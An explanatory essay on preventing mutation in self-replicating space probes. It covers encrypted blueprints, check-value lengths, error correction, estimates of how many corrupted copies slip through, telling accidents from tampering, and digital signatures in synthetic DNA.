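No accordion is a standard yet. In June 2025, NIST's *PRE-DRAFT Call for Comments* proposed three, and in January 2026, Sönmez Turan's *Advances in NIST Symmetric-Key Standards* still described them as a proposal. One needs a version of AES with 256-bit blocks, which NIST is still developing, according to ETN's *Maailman tärkein salausalgoritmi täytti 25 vuotta*. All three could encrypt a trillion-bit blueprint, since even the one with the lowest length limit must accept messages of 2⁴⁸ bits, about 281 trillion. NIST would like an accordion to need little more than twice as much computation as its usual one-pass mode.

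An accordion needs more than one pass over the data because the first bit of the output has to depend on the last bit of the input. *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check*, an online forum discussion, proposes a single-pass scheme in which the meaning of each byte depends on a checksum of the bytes before it, so that after a mutation "hello" might read "ifmmp". But damage spreads only forwards, so an error leaves all earlier bytes intact, and an error in the last byte changes only that byte. If the running checksum has eight bits, about one in 256 later random errors also returns it to the correct value, and the probe then reads the remaining instructions correctly. Before proposing this scheme, the author had concluded that checksums and error correction would probably be enough, after another user pointed out how rarely error-correcting memory fails.

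### What scrambling can detect

Decrypting a damaged blueprint produces a random string, but the cipher doesn't detect the error, so a separate check is needed to recognise that the string isn't a blueprint. Bellare points out in lecture slides that with cipher block chaining, every string of blocks decrypts to something, so a reader who accepts any output has no protection.

Bellare and Rogaway, in *Encode-then-encipher encryption* (2000), showed that the protection a reader can get depends on redundancy, the share of all possible strings that break the rules of the format. Suppose the blueprint has n bits and only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ possible strings are well formed. A random string then passes the format test with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so scrambling followed by that test acts like a k-bit check. The redundancy can be anywhere in the blueprint.

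Bellare and Rogaway proved this for ciphers whose encryption and decryption both look random, and showed that random-looking encryption alone isn't enough. Errors occur in the encrypted text, so detecting them depends on how they spread when the probe decrypts it.

In a hypothetical format with one-byte instructions, half of the 256 byte values are valid codes. The table gives the approximate chance that a blueprint still contains only valid codes after one bit flips in storage.

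| Encryption | What the flip damages | Chance that only valid codes remain |
|---|---|---|
| Counter mode | One bit | 1 in 2 |
| XTS | One block | 1 in 65,536 |
| Cipher block chaining | One block and a bit of the next | 1 in 131,072 |
| Package transform or accordion | The whole blueprint | Effectively zero |

With full scrambling, a corrupted blueprint passes only if all 125 billion bytes happen to be valid, so even a slightly redundant format gives a very strong check. If 255 of the 256 byte values were valid, k would still be about 700 million, and the strength of the cipher would be the limit. But if the makers had compressed the blueprint so well that every string was valid, k would be zero and the probe would accept random noise.

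The makers can avoid this without analysing their format by adding a row of zeros before encrypting, as Rivest suggested, and having the probe check for them after decryption. Chen and colleagues require that with τ such bits, an invalid text should pass with a probability of at most 2^(−τ). With 128 zeros, that limit equals the miss rate of a good 128-bit hash.

The probe must test the whole decrypted text before acting on any of it. In the format with 128 valid codes, a constructor that started immediately would carry out an average of one random instruction before it reached an invalid one. With 255 valid codes, the average would be 255.

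A CRC loses its guarantees if it is encrypted along with the blueprint. The toy code with the generator 1011 has 16 valid strings out of 128 and catches every one-bit and two-bit error. If the makers encrypt the seven bits before storing them, any error, even a single flipped bit, makes them decrypt to one of the 127 other strings at random. Fifteen of those are valid, so 12 per cent of errors pass the check. A 32-bit CRC encrypted this way would miss one single-bit error in 4.3 billion, while an unencrypted one misses none. To keep the guarantees, the makers have to calculate the CRC from the encrypted text.

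### Brittleness without a brittle machine

Scrambling also makes small changes reliably produce a replicator that doesn't work, a property Freitas and Merkle want from the design of the machine itself. They quote Yudkowsky's question of whether designers have audited a replicator against all likely point mutations. They also cite the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler, who thinks mechanical replicators are so brittle by nature that building one capable of evolution would be a separate and difficult project.

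Such an audit would be enormous, because a trillion-bit blueprint has a trillion possible single flips and about 5 × 10²³ double ones. Some of them, like the flip in the offspring limit, will certainly leave the machine working. With full scrambling, a small change to the stored blueprint no longer produces a small change in the design. The designers then only have to ask what share of all strings would work, instead of what share of slightly altered blueprints would. That share is at most 2⁻ᵏ, and probably far smaller, because most strings of valid codes don't describe a machine that can do anything.

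### Scrambling compared with checking a digest

A digest check gives a probe the same protection against accidents as encryption, so encryption is worth using only if it has some other advantage. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked why a CRC or a fast hash wouldn't be enough, since it needs less computation. Another replied that a machine might still work if its check broke, but couldn't read its instructions if its decryption routine broke.

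Encryption has an advantage over a digest check. One flipped bit can disable a digest check and leave the probe building as before, but a probe that skips decryption has only noise to build from. A flipped bit could also disable the test of the blueprint's format, but a probe with a damaged blueprint would then try to follow random instructions, which are very unlikely to describe a working replicator.

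The advantage of encryption is smaller if the parent's check also covers the checking routine, because a mutation then requires two errors, one to disable the parent's check and another to alter the blueprint. Encryption protects against that combination but adds a few hours of computing for each child.

When an error remains after correction, the parent normally discards the copy and makes another, whichever method it uses. The methods differ when a probe has only one copy and its nearest sibling is light years away. With a plain blueprint and a CRC for each block, the probe can identify the damaged block, read all the others, and might be able to continue tasks that don't need the damaged part. With an encrypted blueprint, one wrong bit makes the whole blueprint unreadable.

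The stored text is still wrong in only one place, however, so an error-correcting code can repair it if the makers apply the code after encryption. If they applied it before encryption, decryption would turn one error into hundreds of billions before the code could correct it.

A parent must also copy the encrypted text directly to its child. Re-encrypting a working copy is as risky as calculating a new check value from it, because any damage already in the copy becomes part of a valid blueprint. The makers' reference digest would still catch the change, provided the encryption always gives the same output for the same blueprint or the digest covers the decrypted text.

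### An editor who holds the key

The controlling intelligence can make the same change on purpose. It decrypts the blueprint, raises the offspring limit from 48 to 176 and encrypts the result. The zeros are still there, all the codes are valid, and every descendant can read the new version. With the package transform alone, it doesn't need a secret to do this, because the transform doesn't use one.

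If a saboteur without the key alters a blueprint encrypted with an accordion, it decrypts to noise, which passes the check with a probability of 2⁻ᵏ. The encryption therefore works like a keyed check value. As with signatures, the blueprint still needs a version number to stop the saboteur from reinstalling an old version.

Sealing the key in a unit that only decrypts wouldn't stop the controlling intelligence, which could edit the decrypted instructions and build a child that reads them unencrypted. Signatures have the same weakness if a parent can build a child that doesn't verify them. But as long as the verifying hardware is intact, a signature stops even an editor who knows everything stored in the probe, while an accordion doesn't, because the key used to decrypt the blueprint can also encrypt an altered one.

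## How many corrupted blueprints each check would let through

An editor who holds the key can get an altered blueprint past the check every time, but accidental corruption passes only by chance. The makers can therefore estimate how often this will happen and choose the length of the check value accordingly. A miss rate of one in four billion is very good for a single probe, but probes that reach every star in a galaxy will make far more than four billion copies.

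Suppose the probes make N copies of the blueprint in total. A fraction q, the residual corruption rate, still contain an error when they reach the final check, so the check has to deal with Nq damaged copies. A well-mixed check value of r bits accepts about one in 2ʳ of them. The expected number of corrupted blueprints that get through is therefore

M = N q 2⁻ʳ.

This formula assumes that the check works, that every parent uses the makers' original check value, and that a damaged blueprint is no more likely to match that value than a random string. A good hash meets the last condition, but a plain sum doesn't. A CRC may let through far fewer or far more corrupted blueprints than the formula predicts, depending on the pattern of the errors. M counts every corrupted blueprint that passes, including those that couldn't build anything, so the number of working mutants should be lower.

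The errors don't have to be independent, because expected values add whether or not the events are connected. But independence affects what M means. If errors are independent, an M of 0.02 means about a 2 per cent chance that one bad probe passes. If a design fault puts the same wrong bits into a million copies, those copies all have the same check value, so they pass or fail together. An M of 0.02 then means a 1 in 50 million chance that all million bad probes pass.

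### One galaxy and a billion galaxies

Wiley estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications, or one per star, and says this is correct to within a factor of ten. That gives N = 10¹¹.

The population would be much larger if a civilization sent replicators to other galaxies. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how it could dismantle Mercury, or a similar planet, to build a swarm of solar collectors, and use their power to launch probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Distant galaxies recede as the universe expands, so the number within reach depends on the probes' speed. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate about 116 million galaxies at half the speed of light, 762 million at 80 per cent and 4.1 billion at 99 per cent. A billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each gives N = 10²⁰.

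No self-replicating probe exists, so q can't be measured. The table assumes 0.001, slightly more than the 0.0006 that CERN's test suggested for a blueprint of a trillion bits.

| Length of check value | Corrupted blueprints accepted, one galaxy | Corrupted blueprints accepted, a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1,500 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| 32 bits | 0.023 | 2.3 × 10⁷ |
| 64 bits | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.005 |
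| 128 bits | 3 × 10⁻³¹ | 3 × 10⁻²² |
| 256 bits | 9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁶¹ |

With a 32-bit value, there is about one chance in 43 that a corrupted blueprint gets through somewhere in the galaxy. That risk, about 2 per cent, is high for machines that might destroy their makers, which was Sagan and Newman's worry. A 64-bit value makes the risk negligible for one galaxy and leaves about one chance in 180 for a billion galaxies. With 128 bits, the risk is negligible even for a billion galaxies.

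Other estimates of N don't change this result much. Wiley calculates that between 100 and 100 billion probes should have reached each star by now, if many civilizations have sent them over the galaxy's history. At the upper end, they would have made about 10²² copies in this galaxy alone. About 0.5 corrupted blueprints would have got through with 64-bit check values, and about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ with 128-bit values. To allow for collisions with dust, Armstrong and Sandberg would launch 40 of the fastest probes at each galaxy. This adds 165 billion copies, which is more than in Wiley's entire mission but far fewer than 10²⁰.

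### How long the check value has to be

To find the length needed for a chosen M, the makers can turn the formula round:

r = log₂(Nq / M), rounded up.

Suppose M, the expected number of corrupted blueprints that the check lets through, must be at most 10⁻⁶. In one galaxy, Nq is 10⁸, so the check needs log₂(10¹⁴) bits, which rounds up to 47. In a billion galaxies, Nq is 10¹⁷ and the check needs 77 bits. Each extra bit halves M, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. The next table shows the length required for other values of q.

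| Residual corruption rate (q) | Bits needed, one galaxy | Bits needed, a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 87 |
| 10⁻³ | 47 | 77 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 37 | 67 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 27 | 57 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 7 | 37 |

The makers therefore don't need to know q accurately. If they guess 0.001 and every copy turns out to be damaged, their check value will be only ten bits too short. A 128-bit value would still be more than long enough, since even 10²⁰ damaged copies would give an M of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

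If q is close to 1, however, N increases too, because it counts every copy the probes test, and a parent that rejects a copy has to make another. On average, a parent makes 1/(1 − q) copies for each good one. If 99 per cent of copies are damaged, that average is a hundred, and the check value needs seven more bits. The wasted copying is probably a bigger problem for the makers than the extra bits.

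### What error correction does to the count

Error correction reduces q. Forethought's *AGI and lock in*, which discusses how institutions could preserve information for very long periods, notes that the chance that random damage changes a majority vote among copies falls exponentially with the number of copies.

In Kowald's model, a probe flies for 500 years between stars. If its blueprint has a trillion bits and its memory flips one bit in 100 billion each day (p = 10⁻¹¹), the blueprint gains about ten wrong bits a day, and nearly two million during the flight. But if the probe keeps three copies and resets each bit to the majority value once a day, an error survives only if the same bit flips in two copies on the same day, which has a chance of about 3p² per bit per day. With five copies, the same bit has to flip in three of them, which has a chance of about 10p³. Multiplying either chance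 by a trillion bits and about 183,000 days gives q.

| Copies in memory | q after 500 years | Damaged blueprints before the final check, one galaxy | Damaged blueprints before the final check, a billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 1 | 10¹¹ | 10²⁰ |
| 3 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 million | 5.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00018 | 180,000 |

Five copies would make the final check almost unnecessary in a single galaxy, but would still leave 180,000 corrupted blueprints across a billion galaxies. A 64-bit (eight-byte) check value would reduce the expected number that go undetected to about 10⁻¹⁴.

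These values of q hold only if the copies fail independently. Forethought points out that this is a fair assumption for small hardware errors but not for larger events. If a meteor hits a computer, no encoding of its data will help. Forethought suggests keeping copies in many different places, which a single probe between stars can't do. It adds that large-scale damage tends to be noticeable and is less likely than a few wrong bits to produce a machine that seems to work normally.

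Giving each block of the blueprint its own check value may change M very little. If damage usually affects one block, that block passes with a probability of 2⁻ʳ and the intact blocks pass anyway, so M is the same as with one check value over the whole blueprint. Then 30 million well-mixed 32-bit values are no better than one. A CRC on each block does better if the damage consists of isolated flips. For the 32,738-bit blocks considered earlier, the chance of a miss was below 10⁻⁴⁰ per copy, so 10²⁰ copies would give an M of less than 10⁻²⁰. But if the damaged blocks are full of noise, the CRC misses one in 4.3 billion and M is again 23 million.

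Block checks are much more useful when copies have many damaged places. If an average of ten blocks per copy are damaged at random, only one copy in about 22,000 is intact. A parent with a single check value has to make about that many copies for each child. Any damaged copy could falsely match the check value, so the probability that the child gets a corrupted blueprint is about 22,000 × 2⁻ʳ. If each block has its own check value, the parent can replace just the ten or so damaged blocks, and the probability falls to about 10 × 2⁻ʳ. A separate 64-bit check on the finished blueprint would divide this probability by another 2⁶⁴.

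### Ellery and Eiben's error budget

*To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (Ellery and Eiben, 2019) proposes error correction to stop self-replicating machines on the Moon from evolving. The machines would build lunar infrastructure from local materials. If each produced two offspring per generation, there would be about two million machines after 13 generations.

Ellery and Eiben say that space systems routinely achieve a bit error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one wrong bit in a billion, and that 10⁻¹⁵ is desirable for a replicator. They appear to have reached the second figure by dividing the first by a maximum population of a million. At that rate, any particular bit would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong in at least one of the machines.

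Ellery and Eiben note, though, that the required rate depends on the blueprint's size. For a blueprint of a million bits, a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ gives a q of 10⁻⁹, so there is one chance in a thousand that any of a million machines has a corrupted blueprint. For a trillion bits, q is 0.001, and about a thousand of the machines would have a corrupted blueprint. To reduce the chance of any corrupted blueprint among the million machines to one in a million by error correction alone, the engineers would need a bit error rate of 10⁻²⁴. They could get about the same result by keeping the rate at 10⁻¹⁵ and adding a 30-bit check value.

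Ellery and Eiben argue that nesting one code inside another can achieve any error rate, but takes more memory. Their example, a standard for spacecraft telemetry, combines a Reed–Solomon code, which can correct up to 16 wrong bytes in every 255, with a convolutional code, which turns each bit into two. Together they need about 2.3 bits of storage for every bit of data. A 125-gigabyte blueprint would take up 286 gigabytes, or 1.4 terabytes if the machine also kept five copies, as they suggest. That much extra storage is reasonable for repairing a blueprint, which a check value can't do, but not for removing the last few corrupted copies when the parent can throw them away.

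They concede that even this may only slow evolution, because errors will eventually appear if the population keeps growing. They add that a counter could limit the number of generations, but the counter is part of the information that error correction has to protect.

In principle they are right, because no finite check value makes M zero. In practice, the machines can expect one undetected error in every 2ʳ/q copies. With a 32-bit value and a q of 0.001, this is about 4 trillion copies, enough for roughly 40 galaxies. With 128 bits it is 3 × 10⁴¹ copies, which makes evolution too slow to be a practical threat. If 10²⁰ probes each made one copy every 500 years, they would take more than 10²⁴ years to make that many, and the last ordinary stars will have burned out after about 10¹⁴ years.

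The lunar machines would also have defences that interstellar probes lack. They would depend on salt from Earth and on metals from a central supply on the Moon, and cutting off either would stop replication. Ellery and Eiben acknowledge that withholding salt wouldn't work even on Mars. A probe that can build copies from materials it finds at another star has no outside supply to cut off, so its makers have to rely more on the blueprint.

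### How accepted errors spread

M is the number of times an error gets past the check. The number of probes that end up with an error may be much larger. A corrupted blueprint that passes has the correct check value, so it will pass the same check in every later generation, and all the descendants will inherit the error.

Suppose each probe builds two daughters and stops, and the error doesn't affect how many a probe builds. Generation g has 2ᵍ probes, so about 2ᵍ × q2⁻ʳ new errors get through in it. Each of these reaches 2ᴳ⁻ᵍ probes in the last generation, G. Multiplying the two gives 2ᴳ × q2⁻ʳ affected probes, whatever g is, because early errors are rarer but have proportionately more descendants. Adding up the contributions of all G generations and dividing by the 2ᴳ probes in the last one gives the share that carry an accepted error:

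G q 2⁻ʳ.

This approximation works as long as the share is small. After 36 generations, the probes have made about 137 billion copies. With a q of 0.001 and a 32-bit check value, the expected number of undetected errors is 0.03, but the expected number of affected probes in the last generation is 0.6. Most such populations would have no affected probes, but rare early errors raise the average. For example, an error in one of the first two daughters has about one chance in two trillion, but it would affect 34 billion probes.

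Inherited corruption does far more harm if there is no final check, or if each parent calculates a new check value from a copy that is already damaged. The share of corrupted blueprints after G generations is then about Gq while it remains small. It reaches 3.5 per cent after 36 generations and 6 per cent after 66, roughly the number needed to make 10²⁰ copies by doubling.

A real expansion could involve many more generations, because probes use up the nearby stars and have to travel outwards. With hops of five light years, as in Kowald's model, a lineage would need 20,000 generations to cross a galaxy 100,000 light years wide. The affected share at the far edge would be about 550 times as large as after 36 generations. Adding ten bits to the check value would offset this increase.

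Armstrong and Sandberg's plan needs only two or three generations to reach nearly every star, since each probe flies straight to its target. They argue that this leaves a spreading civilization less room to evolve towards rapid, wasteful expansion. Fewer generations also mean fewer inherited errors, but each parent has far more children. If the first replicator to arrive in a galaxy has a corrupted blueprint that passed the check, it could send the same error to 100 billion stars.

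The formula for the share doesn't apply to an error that increases the number of offspring, such as the change from 48 to 176. The makers should look at M instead, because a single error of this kind may be enough to cause a runaway.

### Can selection find a way past the check?

Natural selection has produced eyes and wings without a designer, so it might also produce an altered blueprint that passes the check, much as a saboteur would do on purpose.

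Selection produces complicated things by accumulating small improvements. An animal with a slightly better eye leaves more descendants, and later changes start from that better eye. A blueprint that fails the check leaves no descendants. The parent makes another copy from its own intact blueprint, so the changes in the rejected copy are lost. A damaged blueprint therefore has to match all r bits of the check value in a single copying step, and earlier failures don't improve its chances.

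It would be different if the check gave partial credit, allowing a probe more offspring the more bits of its check value were correct. With a 32-bit CRC, a mutant lineage could then correct its check value one bit at a time, in at most 32 steps, and each step would give it more descendants. Partial credit wouldn't help much with a cryptographic hash, because if a blueprint matched 100 bits out of 128, the next change to it would scramble all of them again. A pass-or-fail check avoids the problem with either kind of check value.

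Selection also has very few damaged copies to act on. At a q of 0.001, all the probes in a billion galaxies produce 10¹⁷ damaged copies in total. A saboteur with a computer that calculates a billion digests a second could test that many altered blueprints in about three years, so 77 bits can be enough to guard against accidents but far too few to stop somebody who is trying to find a match.

If an undetected error disabled the check itself, selection could begin to accumulate changes in that lineage. Suppose the checking routine takes up 8,000 of the blueprint's trillion bits, and errors are equally likely to fall anywhere. With a 32-bit check value, 23 million errors would get through in a billion galaxies, but only about 0.2 of them would be expected to fall in the checking routine. Disabling the check also has very little immediate advantage, since it saves only about an hour of computing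 per child, out of centuries of travelling and building. Selection would do little to spread such a mutant until its descendants acquired a more useful change.

Ellery and Eiben mention experiments in Avida, a computer environment in which self-copying programs compete. The experiments indicate that a program can replicate but not evolve if every possible mutation stops it from replicating. Ellery and Eiben suggest that engineers might design machines that stop working after any mutation. The audit of a trillion possible flips suggests that designing the machinery itself this way would be difficult, but with a check value, all but about one in 2ʳ damaged copies fail to replicate.

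### When more bits stop helping

M halves with each extra bit only if chance matches are the main way for damaged blueprints to get through. Suppose one probe in a million has a faulty checking circuit that accepts everything. Of the 10⁸ damaged copies in one galaxy, about 100 will meet such a circuit and pass, even with a 256-bit digest. If φ is the probability that the check fails in this way, then for small φ the formula becomes

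M = N q (2⁻ʳ + φ).

With a φ of one in a million, the makers gain almost nothing by going much beyond 20 bits.

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, found the same kind of limit in whether an entity could survive forever by copying itself. If the copies fail independently, the entity has a non-zero chance of surviving indefinitely even when the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of time. But in practice they expect the main risks to be those that affect every copy, including errors in the system that detects and replaces lost copies. They suggest several independent systems, with a further system to replace any that fail.

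A probe could similarly have its parent and its own processor each check the blueprint. If their circuits fail independently, φ falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹². This gives an M of about 0.0001 for one galaxy, but still 100,000 for a billion galaxies. A third independent check would reduce M for a billion galaxies to 0.1, and a fourth would reduce it to 10⁻⁷. The gain depends entirely on the checks failing independently. If a bug makes the checking program skip the last block, every probe will skip it. And if the makers calculated the check value from a blueprint that was already wrong, every check will accept the faulty blueprint.

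No check on the blueprint can stop the build-up of construction defects that Kowald describes. In his toy model, each generation works 95 per cent as well as the one before, and replication stops after 45 generations, when performance has dropped to 10 per cent of the original and the probes are 225 light years from home. The 5 per cent loss is an assumption, and Kowald accepts that sufficiently accurate machines could avoid the decline, as living cells do. But he thinks rational makers wouldn't make probes that accurate, because the accuracy would slow replication and the makers wouldn't live to see the distant results.

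His economic argument doesn't apply to the check value. Lengthening it from 32 bits to 128 adds 12 bytes and at most about an hour of computing per child, so makers who cared only about nearby stars would have little reason to use a shorter one. Their probes might carry a perfect blueprint until their tools were too inaccurate to follow it.

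## Telling an accident from a deliberate change after a check fails

When a blueprint doesn't match its digest, something has changed, but the mismatch doesn't reveal what or why, since one flipped bit and a rewritten program both produce a digest unrelated to the original. The cause matters because a probe can repair random corruption from a good copy, but an editor who altered the blueprint once can alter it again after the repair.

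A probe can learn more about a failure from CRCs and an error-correcting code than from a digest alone. Suppose the makers calculate a SHA-256 digest of the whole blueprint and a 32-bit CRC for each block, then add an error-correcting code over the blocks and their CRCs. When a probe reads the blueprint, the decoder repairs what it can and lists the positions it changed. The CRCs identify any blocks that are still wrong, and the digest shows whether the result matches the makers' blueprint.

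### When both checks fail

If a few scattered bits have flipped, the CRCs and the digest both fail. The error-correcting code flips the bits back, and the probe repeats both checks. A matching digest confirms the repair. *Architectural Techniques to Enable Reliable and Scalable Memory Systems* (2017) describes a memory design called Citadel that also rechecks its repairs, but with only a CRC. When the CRC fails, Citadel corrects a single bit and recalculates the CRC. If it still doesn't match, Citadel treats the error as a multi-bit error and switches to a slower, stronger code.

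Scattered bit flips usually mean an accident, since an editor who understood the checks would have little reason to leave both failing. A careless editor could still flip the top bit of the offspring limit and leave the same evidence as a cosmic ray, but the correction would undo the edit, so the wrong diagnosis would do no immediate harm. The probe should still keep a list of corrected positions, because if the same bit is wrong again after every repair, the cause is probably a defective memory cell or a persistent editor, not radiation.

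When a large block is missing, the failed CRCs show where the gap is, which makes the repair easier. The Reed–Solomon code that Ellery and Eiben describe can correct 16 wrong bytes in every 255, but it can fill in 32 missing bytes when their positions are known, because the decoder then has to work out only their values. If the makers spread each group of 255 bytes over 255 different blocks, losing one block removes only one byte from each group.

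If part of a blueprint is missing, the edges of the gap give some evidence of its cause. A failed chip or an interrupted write tends to leave a gap that starts and stops at the boundaries of the hardware's storage units. A deliberate deletion is more likely if the gap covers exactly one routine, such as the one that checks blueprints.

### When the CRC passes and the digest fails

An editor who adjusts spare bits to keep the CRC the same leaves a blueprint that passes the CRC and fails the digest, a result that random corruption rarely produces. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a deliberate change versus an accident are the odds before the checks multiplied by how many times more likely the result is under a deliberate change than under an accident.

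Suppose that random corruption affects one copy in 1,000, and that tampering with a repaired CRC affects one in a billion. Before the checks, random corruption is a million times as likely. But tampering of this kind always produces the observed result, while a 32-bit CRC misses only 2⁻³² of random changes. The odds of tampering are therefore

(10⁻⁹ × 1) / (0.001 × 2⁻³²) ≈ 4,300 to 1.

The one-in-a-billion figure is a guess, and the answer is proportional to it. If tampering were 4,300 times rarer, the odds would be even.

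The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the blueprint is intact and the stored digest is damaged. *RAID Organizations for Improved Reliability and Performance* (2023) notes that a mismatch can mean damage to either the data or the checksum, but that the data are more likely to be damaged because they take up more space. That argument no longer holds once the CRC has passed, because damage to the blueprint would almost certainly have made it fail. If a typical accident flips one of a trillion bits, the chance that it hits the 256-bit digest is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Multiplied by 0.001, this is almost the same as the probability of a random change that the CRC misses, so including it lowers the odds of tampering to about 2,000 to 1.

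A probe can tell a changed blueprint from a flipped bit in the stored digest by comparing the stored digest with the one it has just calculated. If the blueprint has changed, the two will differ in about half of their 256 bits, while a flip in the stored digest makes them differ in only one. Andrew Ayer made this comparison in 2021 for a public log of website certificates that stored a digest for every entry. He found that one stored digest differed from the correct one by a single bit, and concluded that a cosmic ray or similar hardware error was more likely than a software bug. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, explains that the log could not recover because somebody would have had to find an entry that matched the wrong digest. A probe's makers can avoid that problem by storing several copies of the digest.

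### Damage before the CRC was calculated

A more serious innocent explanation is that the parent calculated a new CRC from a working copy that was already damaged. The CRC will then match, but the makers' digest won't.

Let u be the probability that this happens to a copy. This event produces the same result as tampering, so the odds now depend on which of the two is more common. The table keeps the other assumptions and leaves out damage to the digest.

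| Probability of damage before the CRC (u) | Odds of tampering | Probability of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,300 to 1 in favour | 99.98% |
| 10⁻¹² | 810 to 1 in favour | 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁹ | Even | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 to 1 against | 0.1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100,000 to 1 against | 0.001% |

A fault that affects only one copy in a million is enough to make tampering very unlikely instead of nearly certain. A longer CRC wouldn't help, because it would also match the damaged data.

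In practice, u may be much higher than 10⁻⁶. In Stone and Partridge's Internet traces, at least one packet in 32,000 had damage that its CRCs missed. At that rate, the odds would be about 31,000 to 1 against tampering. A blueprint is far larger than a packet, so its u could be higher still.

Memory with error correction doesn't reduce u to zero, because error-correcting codes protect data in memory but not in the circuits that process it (*Calibrating the Checksum*, 2026).

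Another certificate log failed in this way. According to haydentherapper in *Handing random bitflips*, an online discussion among developers, a bit flipped after the software had extracted the contents of a certificate but before it calculated their digest. If the bit had flipped later, the digest would have been right and the operators could have corrected the stored entry. Instead, the log had a valid digest of a damaged entry, and that entry no longer matched the certificate it came from, which had been signed earlier.

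The makers can remove most of this uncertainty by having every probe inherit the original CRCs along with the digest. Before launch, they confirm that both match the same blueprint. To go undetected by the CRCs, a blueprint damaged later would then have to match a CRC computed before the damage, and u applies only to hardware or software that replaces the CRCs without permission.

### Comparing the blueprint with an intact copy

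If the probe can get a copy that matches the makers' digest, perhaps from a sibling, it can find exactly what changed. It should compare the CRCs first. If the data differ but the CRCs are identical, somebody probably adjusted spare bits to preserve the old value. If the CRCs differ too, something recalculated them after the change. That could have been a faulty parent or an editor who could overwrite them, so the probe then has to examine the altered data.

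Hardware faults often leave noise, whereas an editor who wants a working probe has to leave meaningful instructions. In the format where half of all byte values are valid codes, 100 random bytes have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of all being valid. Valid code doesn't prove that somebody edited the blueprint, though, because a disk can return an old version of a block, or a block from somewhere else, and that block will contain good instructions and a valid CRC. The probe should search earlier versions and the rest of the blueprint for the same code before it classifies the change as deliberate.

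A one-bit difference is harder to interpret because it is too short to look like either code or noise, but its position can still help show whether it was deliberate. Suppose u is 10⁻⁶, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 against tampering. Suppose also that the makers listed in advance 1,000 bits that an editor would want to change, including the top bit of the offspring limit. A random flip in a trillion-bit blueprint has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting a listed bit. If the altered bit is on the list, and an editor would certainly have chosen a listed bit, the odds become a million to one in favour of tampering.

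This assumes that faults are equally likely to hit any bit, which disk failures show is often false. The makers also have to write the list beforehand, because people can find a motive for almost any change once they have seen it.

Reproducing a change doesn't prove what caused it either. Astronomy (2026) describes a glitch in a Mario video game in which the character shot up through a floor. A player deliberately flipped one bit of the character's height and got a very similar jump, but nobody can be certain that a bit flip caused the original one.

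Biologists have the same difficulty with plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes into bacteria. McGuffie and Barrick (2024) analysed more than 50,000 engineered plasmids and found 217 widespread variants of standard genetic parts that no catalogue listed. Three in five plasmids had at least one. Few of the parts had a known history, so it was hard to tell whether a variant began as a mutation or a researcher's edit.

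### Digital signatures in synthetic DNA

Diptendu Kar, Indrajit Ray, Jean Peccoud and their colleagues have built the closest thing to a signed blueprint inside a replicator. They first proposed it in 2018, in *Digital Signatures to Ensure the Authenticity and Integrity of Synthetic DNA Molecules*, to let a laboratory confirm who made a plasmid and whether anybody had altered it. Earlier researchers had put watermarks into DNA, and Heider and Barnekow (2007), in *DNA-based watermarks using the DNA-Crypt algorithm*, protected theirs against mutations with an error-correcting code. But a watermark doesn't depend on the rest of the sequence, so it remains valid if somebody changes a gene elsewhere.

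Kar, Ray and colleagues describe an improved version in *Synthesizing DNA Molecules with Identity-based Digital Signatures to Prevent Malicious Tampering*. The software calculates a SHA-256 digest of the plasmid's sequence and signs it with the author's secret key. It then translates the signature into the four DNA letters, each standing for two bits. The signature goes into the plasmid between two ten-letter tags, together with the author's public researcher number, a plasmid number and a Reed–Solomon code that covers everything. The researcher number serves as the public key, and a trusted authority issues the matching secret key.

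DNA presents some problems that a computer file doesn't. A plasmid has no beginning, and a sequencing machine can read either of its two strands, so a plasmid of N letters has 2N correct readings. Kar and colleagues solved this by calculating the signature as if the sequence began where the signature sits. Living cells also mutate, and a laboratory can't cheaply ask for the plasmid again as a computer asks for a lost packet. If the signature fails, the software therefore applies the error-correcting code and tries again. It reports one of several results:

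| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The signature is valid | The sequence is unchanged |
| The signature is valid after correction | One or two letters have changed |
| The code can't correct the sequence | There are too many changes |
| Correction succeeds but the signature still fails | Somebody edited the plasmid and recalculated the code, or the code made a wrong correction |

The last result resembles a CRC that passes while the digest fails, because anybody can recalculate the error-correcting code but only the author can produce a new signature. As with the CRC, this can also happen by accident, because the decoder can restore the wrong version of a sequence with too many mutations. Kar and colleagues list careless assembly, malicious change, spontaneous mutation and a wrong label as possible reasons for an invalid signature, but their software doesn't distinguish between them.

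When correction succeeds, the software shows which letters were wrong, so the user can judge whether they affect an important gene. But it can't distinguish a mutation from a deliberate change of one or two letters. Correcting the file also doesn't change the DNA in the tube, so a user who ignores the warning will work with the altered plasmid.

Kar and colleagues inserted a signature into pUC19, a common laboratory plasmid. *Cryptographic approaches to authenticating synthetic DNA sequences*, by Berezin, Peccoud and colleagues, reports that in later experiments a signature didn't affect the growth of bacterial colonies, their resistance to antibiotics or the activity of a test gene. The standard 32-letter error-correction code corrects two errors, and any further change invalidates the signature. A longer code would correct more errors, but Kar and colleagues' code handles only substituted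 letters, not inserted or deleted ones.

A mutation in one of the tags could stop the software from finding the signature. To test this, Kar and colleagues altered the tags in sequence files and tried five methods of finding the closest match. Three methods always found the right place, while the worst succeeded only 35 per cent of the time. This was a test of the software, so it doesn't show how long a signature would survive in a population of dividing cells.

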